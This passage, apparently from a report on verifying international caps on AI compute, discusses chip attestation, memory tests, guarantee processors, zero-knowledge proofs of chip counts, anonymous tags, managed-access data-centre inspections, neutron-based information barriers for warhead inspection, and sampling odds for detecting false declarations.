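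*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify, so the bill wouldn't necessarily make chips answer pings. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random and that owners could therefore prepare for the auditors.

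The bigger gap for a compute agreement is that the bill covers only chips in foreign countries. It would exempt chips that American companies use at home, which a Chinese verifier would care about most.

### Is the chip present and working?

Monfared and colleagues looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the maker's keys. Their tests rely on physical capabilities that a cheaper machine lacks. The most promising test uses the H100's large, fast memory.

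The tester fills 60 gigabytes of the chip's memory with random data. She then sends fresh random numbers at an unpredictable moment within the next two minutes, and the chip has to combine them with the stored data and return a hash. The answer comes quickly if the data is still in the chip's own memory, but takes longer if the operator has moved it to the server's ordinary memory, because the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 measurements on an H100, the response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect even over a network.

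The researchers then ran AI models on the same chip. A model with 72 billion parameters needed so much memory that it pushed out some of the test data, so the answer came late. Passing the test therefore shows that a chip with this kind of memory is present and that most of the memory isn't being used for something else.

Monfared and colleagues also tried puzzles that keep a chip calculating, such as repeated hashing or multiplying large tables of numbers. These took longer when the chip was also running an AI model, and longer still with larger models. The delay helps a verifier who wants to know how heavily a chip is in use, but in a compute declaration it would also reveal how busy A's customers' machines were, which is an unwanted disclosure. The puzzles also used much more power than the memory test.

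Small rounding differences in a chip's arithmetic can identify its model, though not the individual chip. This would let a verifier check the conversion into H100-equivalents, but the declaring country could still substitute one H100 for another.

The memory test could stop such substitution if the verifier tested every chip at once. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it can't hold a second 60-gigabyte block of random data to answer for another chip. Testing a random sample wouldn't work, because a real chip outside the sample could answer for a missing one. Testing all 240,000 H100s at A's site in North would take about 14 million gigabytes of random data, which would have to come from on-site machines that both sides trusted.

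Monfared and colleagues haven't measured how often the tests wrongly pass or fail a chip, or set exact time limits for each type of hardware. They present the tests as statistical evidence to use alongside attestation.

### A second processor beside the chip

The most ambitious proposal puts a small trusted computer next to every AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this computer a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would share a sealed enclosure with one or more AI chips and see all data and instructions going in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate system would erase the private key and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

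For a compute declaration, the processor could sign a statement giving the chip's type and approximate location. The processors could also combine their statements into one signed total, so that a verifier wouldn't see the statement for any individual chip. The processors could replace much of the complicated cryptography if every party trusted them.

To earn that trust, Petrie and colleagues would make the design open source and let all parties monitor the supply chain. They would also require regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months, and have the processor block any chip that missed one. Under a 90-day reporting rule, each update could also serve as a count of the chips.

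Operators may worry about the processor because it has access to far more information than a chip count, and governments could program it to enforce limits on training. In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A processor for counting chips doesn't need an off switch, so an agreement could exclude one.

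Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart think that one version could be ready in under two years, including testing, and that operators could then add it to existing chips.

### How ready is the technology?

*Hardware-Level Governance* rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. It calls a method "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype.

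| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Register of individual chips | Near-term |
| Location by signal delay, using software | Near-term |
| Location built into hardware, with strong protection against tampering | Requires R&D |
| Attestation based on today's commercial chips | Near-term |
| Attestation that could withstand a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processors | Requires R&D |

The ratings drop when the attacker is a government, but the paper argues that a treaty doesn't need tamper-proof hardware. As with nuclear safeguards, it may be enough that tampering would leave evidence. That seems right for a chip count, because a state would have to tamper with tens of thousands of chips to hide a meaningful amount of capacity, and inspectors would need to find only a few of them.

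New hardware also takes years to develop and deploy. The paper cites an estimate that secure meters for AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

### From a factory key to a national total

A state could combine several of these links with the proofs from earlier sections. The 24,000 newer chips that A has just installed in North can serve as an example.

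1. The maker signs a certificate for each chip with its public key and type. It also commits to the full list of certificates, so it can't quietly change the list later.
2. A puts its chips' certificates into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. It also publishes a Pedersen commitment to the number 24,000.
3. The verifier then announces a random challenge. Every chip signs it, and the signatures go to A, not to her.
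4. A produces a zero-knowledge proof about its hidden records. It shows that the maker signed every certificate in the tree, that each chip signed the new challenge, that no certificate appears twice and that the number of certificates equals the committed figure.
5. The government converts A's commitment into H100-equivalents, adds it to the others and makes the cap proof.

To prove that no certificate appears twice, A sorts the certificates by number and shows that each number is larger than the one before. The verifier receives a root, a commitment and a proof. If A pads the tree to a standard size, the verifier can't tell from the tree's size how many chips A has.

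The proof would be much larger than a cap proof. Bünz and colleagues needed 20 seconds to prove one SHA-256 hash. At that rate, a laptop would take five and a half days to prove one hash for each chip. Checking signatures inside a proof takes even longer. But newer proof systems are faster, and A could divide the work among its many machines.

As described, the proof catches A if it claims chips that don't exist. It doesn't catch A if it leaves out real ones. For that, the proof has to cover every certificate on the maker's list of deliveries to A and show what happened to each chip. (Matching the maker's list against many buyers' declarations is a job for the joint computations in the previous section.)

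### Counting each chip once without naming it

In that chain, A sees every certificate and could hand them over or lose them in a leak. Alternatively, the chips themselves could hide their identities. The simplest method would be to give a large batch of chips the same key, but then the verifier couldn't tell whether 1,000 answers came from 1,000 chips or from one. Anyone who extracted that key could also answer for the whole batch.

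David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced a better tool, the group signature, in 1991. Each member has its own key, and a signature proves that some member made it but doesn't reveal which one. A group manager can usually identify the signer in a dispute. Anonymous credentials work similarly. The maker signs a chip's secret number, and the chip later proves in zero knowledge that it has such a signature, without revealing the signature or the number.

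Neither tool alone prevents a chip from answering twice. For this the chip also has to produce a tag (a number, unrelated to the physical tags above):

tag = b^s

Here s is the chip's secret, and b is a public number that everyone derives by hashing the name of the count, such as "first quarter of 2027". The chip proves that the s in its tag is the one the maker signed, so it can't produce a second tag.

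Here are two chips with secrets 3 and 5, in the toy arithmetic that keeps the remainder after division by 23.

| | First quarter, b = 4 | Second quarter, b = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip with s = 3 | 18 | 16 |
| Chip with s = 5 | 12 | 8 |

If the first chip answers twice in the first quarter, 18 appears twice and the verifier counts it once. In the second quarter she sees 16 and 8, but with numbers of realistic size she can't tell which came from the chip that produced 18, so she can't follow a chip from one quarter to the next. If all countries use the same b, a chip that two of them declare will produce the same tag in both declarations.

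The verifier can count the tags to learn how many chips answered. If A's chips replied to her directly, she would learn A's total. The operators could mix their chips' replies before sending them, so that she would learn only the country's total. To hide that total too, the country would need a proof like A's in the longer chain.

Computer makers have used this idea before. In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation, a scheme for the security modules in ordinary computers, and the industry standard for those modules adopted it. The scheme includes an optional tag of this kind. The H100's certificates identify individual chips, so Nvidia would have to add the feature in firmware or in a later chip.

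Anonymity makes a stolen key harder to notice. With ordinary certificates, a verifier could investigate a chip that seemed to have moved 1,000 kilometres since the last count. With anonymous tags, she would notice a stolen key only if two machines used it in the same count. If she recovered the secret, she could calculate its tag and exclude it.

### Silent chips and distrusted makers

Some honestly declared chips will not respond to checks, perhaps because they are broken, switched off or still in a warehouse. Location checks work only once chips are installed and connected. Older chips may have no suitable key. Inspectors could tag these chips and count them by eye, or operators could add the kind of secondary processor that Scher and Thiergart describe.

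The chipmaker is harder to replace. If Nvidia certifies the chips, a Chinese verifier has to believe that the US government hasn't ordered Nvidia to leave some chips off the list or give two chips the same key. An American verifier would have the same doubts about Huawei. Chinese officials have already warned Nvidia against putting tracking features in its chips. The physical links help because a government can check its own tags and run memory tests without trusting the chipmaker's keys. It could also send inspectors to watch the keys being installed at the factory, if the other government agreed.

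A maker also cannot easily change the cryptography once a chip has left the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance* warns that if a method built into the hardware becomes unsafe, the owner may have to replace the hardware. Device keys commonly use elliptic curves. If the weaknesses announced in December 2026 affect these curves, someone with the attack method could work out a chip's private key from its public certificate, without touching the chip. Any new AI chip meant for treaty use should probably have a post-quantum key from the start.

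Because of these gaps, a verifier can't expect every chip to respond, but she can ask what happened to the ones that don't. Suppose the maker's records show that it delivered 270,000 chips for A's site in North.

| What happened to them | Chips |
|---|---|
| Answered the challenge | 258,000 |
| In sealed crates | 6,000 |
| Certified as destroyed | 4,000 |
| Unexplained | 2,000 |
| **Delivered** | **270,000** |

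The first two rows make up the 264,000 chips that A declares. A could use a range proof to show that the unexplained number is below an agreed limit, without revealing the other figures. Even if all 2,000 were the newer type and running in secret, they would add only 5,000 H100-equivalents, and the country's margin is 100,000. But filling C's hidden site with the newer type would take 60,000 chips, and a gap that large would be hard to explain by breakages.

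## What do inspectors learn when they check a declared site?

A chip that a state has left out of its declaration won't respond to an electronic challenge, so inspectors have to visit the site to look for it. That visit could undo much of the protection described so far. If A's site in North has 32 H100s in each rack, its 240,000 H100s fill 7,500 racks. An inspector could count the racks while walking the rows and closely estimate the number of chips, which a cap proof had kept secret.

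### Why visits are still necessary

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. In late 2024, they thought secure location checks built into chips were at least two years away.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) describes four ways to hide chips at a declared data centre. The operator could mix them in with declared chips, put them in a room that supposedly has none, build a secret room, or keep moving them to places the inspectors won't look at again. Baker proposes counting the chips in the server rooms, comparing the building with its plans and watching the exits. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that inspectors also check that the chips are approved models and that nobody has tampered with them.

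Random sampling makes some of this work quick. Suppose 5,000 of A's 264,000 chips in North have gone missing. By Baker's formula, inspectors who ask to see 121 chips, chosen at random from the list of serial numbers, have a 90% chance of finding that at least one is missing. But a sample from the declared list can't reveal undeclared chips, which matter more under a cap. Inspectors have to look inside the rooms to find those.

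### What a visitor could see

An expert could tell from the network equipment whether a hall's chips can work together on one large training run. Pipes to the racks suggest liquid cooling, which the newest chips usually need, and the size of the pumps suggests how many more chips the operator expects to add. Empty halls and unused electrical connections would reveal A's 116 megawatts of spare power, which B could otherwise only estimate from a permit. Labels on crates might show the supplier and delivery date.

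In a shared building, a visitor might also see tenants' names on cages (locked, fenced-off areas) and could compare how much space each tenant takes. Some companies use chips they designed themselves and might not want a visitor to see even the outside of a server.

How much of this is new to the inspector depends on the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, she would already know the chip types, quantities and interconnects, so she would mainly learn about the tenants, the cooling and the room to expand. If the state had given her only a cap proof, almost everything she saw would be new.

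### Managed access

The chemical and nuclear agreements deal with this through managed access, which lets a site hide agreed sensitive things while still answering the inspectors' question. The most detailed rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's section on challenge inspections. One member can request such an inspection at any facility in another member's territory, declared or not, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The inspected state may

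- remove sensitive papers from offices,
- cover equipment and displays with shrouds,
- log off computers and turn off instruments,
- ask the inspectors to pick a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms in a sensitive building, and
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

A state that covers or closes off part of a site must make every reasonable effort to show that the hidden part has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a shroud or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may not use national security as an excuse to conceal a breach. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable.

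The inspection team may not include anyone from the requesting or the inspected state. If China requested a challenge inspection in the United States under rules like these, the inspectors would come from other countries. This would reassure an American operator, although China could ask to send an observer.

The model Additional Protocol for nuclear inspections allows managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, among other things (reprinted in Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Inspectors must still be able to give credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state can say in advance where it may want managed access, so the two sides needn't argue about it when inspectors arrive. One IAEA example is a route that avoids certain areas of a building but still shows inspectors what the building is for.

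No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well its rules on shrouding and restricted access would work against a state that is hiding something.

### A building with several tenants

Suppose D's site in South has 50 cages with 2,000 H100-equivalents each, and D rents them to an AI developer, a bank and a government ministry. A visit under managed access could go like this.

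1. D gives the inspectors a floor plan with numbered cages and no names, and marks the ministry's cages as sensitive.
2. D's staff cover the name plates and the fronts of the network switches, and turn off the screens.
3. The inspectors choose ten cages at random. In each, they count the servers and have staff open a few so that they can count the chips inside.
4. They walk through the storerooms, the empty halls and the plant rooms, and compare the walls with the plan.
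5. Other inspectors stay at the exits and check what leaves.

If five of the 50 cages held twice as many chips as D had declared, the inspectors would have a 69% chance of choosing at least one of them. They would learn the size of ten cages but not who rented them.

The ministry might refuse to let anyone into a cage the inspectors had chosen. D would then have to answer the question by other means, such as a view from the door, a visit by one inspector or a reading from the cage's power meter. The meter is the weakest of these because switched-off chips use no power.

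D may have no right to open the cages, since the servers belong to its tenants. Rental contracts would need a clause that allows inspections, and national law would have to support it. A country can also set its own limits on inspections. Under the U.S. Code, for example, IAEA inspectors may not examine financial data unless the Additional Protocol requires it. A similar rule for data centres could keep inspectors from seeing D's rents and invoices without hiding any chips.

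### Devices that only answer yes or no

Sometimes the only measurement that would convince an inspector is one the host has to keep secret. Arms control researchers have worked on this problem for nuclear warheads, whose radiation would help to reveal their design. The traditional solution is an information barrier, a set of technical and procedural measures for taking unclassified measurements of a classified object (definition quoted in Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). In practice, a sealed device measures the warhead, compares the result with the expected one and turns on a green or a red light.

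Both the host and the inspector have reason to distrust the device. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012), in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, note that the host must be confident in an inspection system before agreeing to it, since a hidden transmitter could reveal the measurement. The inspector worries that the host has rigged the light to turn green regardless of what the device measures.

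An alternative is never to record the secret. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and hits a row of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the detectors would normally record a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host preloads the detectors with the negative of that picture, out of the inspector's sight.

Suppose the beam would make 1,200 marks on a detector with nothing in the way, and the warhead lets through enough neutrons for 700. The host preloads the detector with 500 marks, so the inspector sees about 1,200. Every other detector also shows about 1,200, whatever the warhead's shape. The counts vary a little by chance, just as they would with an unobstructed beam, so she learns nothing from the variation either.

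A cheating host could load the detectors with the negative of a fake warhead. To catch this, the inspector compares the warhead with a reference that she has reason to think is genuine, such as one she picked from a deployed missile. The host brings two loaded sets of detectors, and she decides at random which set to use on which object. If one set matches the real warhead and the other matches the fake, there is a 50% chance that she uses each set on the wrong object, and then both pictures come out wrong. A fake would pass ten such tests about once in 1,000 attempts.

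### The warhead experiments

In 2016 researchers from Princeton and its plasma physics laboratory tested the method on a stand-in for a warhead, a pattern of aluminium and steel cubes about five centimetres wide, hidden under a black cover. The seven detectors behind it contained tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they had no electronics that someone could bug. The researchers measured each pattern ten times and added up the results. With nothing in the beam, about 1,191 bubbles would have formed in each detector.

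| Object under the cover | Probability of a mismatch this large by chance |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The matching object produced a flat result, from which an inspector would have learned nothing about the cubes. Swapping steel for aluminium was the hardest change to detect. Whether 1.3% counts as a failure would depend on the limit the two sides had agreed on. When an object didn't match, traces of its pattern appeared in the result, so a host that cheats risks revealing something about its object. This gives the host another reason to be honest.

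The test used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Princeton University (2016) lists questions the test left open, including how to confirm that the target warhead is the right one, how to guard the loaded detectors so that both sides trust them, and how to use neutron beams safely near real warheads. In 2018, a team at MIT tested a different design in which gamma rays pass through the object and then through a foil whose composition only the host knows.

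### A chip counter behind a barrier

In warhead inspections, the host admits how many warheads there are and hides what is inside them. Anyone can look up what an AI chip such as the H100 is, but the host usually wants to hide how many it has. An information barrier for chips would therefore have to measure a quantity.

Power is the easiest quantity to measure. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 10,000 H100s should draw 14 megawatts when they all run a demanding test program. A sealed meter that allowed a 5% error would turn on a red light if more than about 500 chips were missing. But a state trying to stay under a cap would be hiding extra chips, and could leave them switched off during the test so that the meter wouldn't detect them.

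A better design might be a camera on a trolley, with a program that counts servers as staff push the trolley along the aisles. The operator would give the device the site's committed chip count and the random number that opens the commitment. The device would check both against the commitment, compare the committed count with its own and show only green or red. Inspectors would still open a random sample of servers to check that each holds the expected number of chips. The site's chip count would stay hidden, and the same commitment could go into the country's cap proof.

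The counting device must accept only a commitment made before the visit, so that an inspector can't find the true count by repeated guesses. Each side would also have to examine the device for hidden functions. But a counter is simpler than a machine that measures warheads, and an error would expose a business secret rather than a weapon design. Such a counter is only an idea so far, and it couldn't search for secret rooms.

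### How many sites must a state open?

A state that has handed over a sealed declaration has to open some of it before anyone can check it. Suppose it has declared N sites, F of them have false records, and inspectors open n at random and visit them. If a visit always exposes a false record, the probability of finding at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − F, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every opened site is honest.

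If 10 of 200 site records are false and inspectors open 20 at random, the chance that they find no false record is 190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181, or about 34%. They therefore have a 66% chance of finding at least one. If they open 40, that chance rises to 90%.

| Sites opened out of 200 | Chance if 10 are false | Chance if 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 66% | 10% |
| 40 | 90% | 20% |
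| 60 | 97% | 30% |

Inspecting the first 20 sites adds 66 percentage points of confidence, while inspecting the next 20 adds only 24. A state that concentrates all its false reporting at one large site is much harder to catch, since inspectors would have to visit 180 sites for a 90% chance of finding it. They could improve their odds by selecting large sites more often, but this would expose the biggest operators most.

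Inspectors could also open 20 sites every quarter, chosen anew from all 200 each time. If the same ten records stayed false, the chance of finding at least one within a year would be almost 99%. By then the inspectors would have seen about 69 different sites, over a third of the list. The number of visits shouldn't be a problem, since Baker reports that the IAEA carried out 2,900 inspections in 2019 and 2020. Operators are more likely to object to the disclosure.

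### Does secrecy shelter cheating?

Anything an operator may cover during an inspection could hide a violation, and an operator with an illegal data hall will naturally describe it as commercially sensitive. Critics can fairly ask why inspectors should accept any limits on what they see.

The usual reply is that a state that fears leaks will declare less. If the state in the example left its ten problem sites off the list, inspectors would never find them by visiting the other 190. Fear of leaks can even prevent inspections. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they worried about trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

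This reply works better for honest operators than for a state that intends to cheat, which would leave sites out whatever the secrecy rules said. The EU's data-centre database also showed that promising full confidentiality doesn't guarantee that operators will report. But a verifier can give up some access without losing much ability to detect false declarations, depending on which rules she accepts. Here is the example again, with 20 of 200 sites opened to inspectors and ten of the 200 declared falsely.

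| Secrecy rule | Chance of finding a false site |
|---|---|
| Tenants' names covered, screens off | 66% |
| Shrouds make inspectors miss one false site in five | 57% |
| Long notice lets the state correct five of the ten false sites | 41% |
| The state chooses which sites to open | 0% if it avoids the false ones |

Inspectors could make up for the shrouds by visiting 25 sites instead of 20, which would bring the chance back to 66%. But extra visits wouldn't make up for letting the state choose the sites, because it could leave the false ones until last.

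Fixed routes have a similar weakness. Under the IAEA's older agreements, routine inspections covered only "strategic points" agreed in advance. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited declared reactors at Iraq's Tuwaitha complex while scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings there. Baker writes that the discovery of Iraq's programme led governments to greatly strengthen inspections. The Additional Protocol now gives inspectors access to any place on a nuclear site. A fixed route through a data centre would be less of a problem if inspectors could leave it to look into any room, even if only from the door.

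The length of notice matters because a state could move servers before inspectors arrive. The Additional Protocol normally requires 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site for certain other checks, and the IAEA can make some routine inspections without any. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are slower. A state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let it into a suspected site. Together, those periods can give the state five days, which might be enough to empty a small data hall.

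To limit this, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site no later than 12 hours after the team arrives in the country. Once at the site, inspectors can check departing lorries but not private cars. That exemption makes sense for tanks of chemicals, but a car could carry dozens of AI chips, so a compute agreement should let inspectors search cars too.
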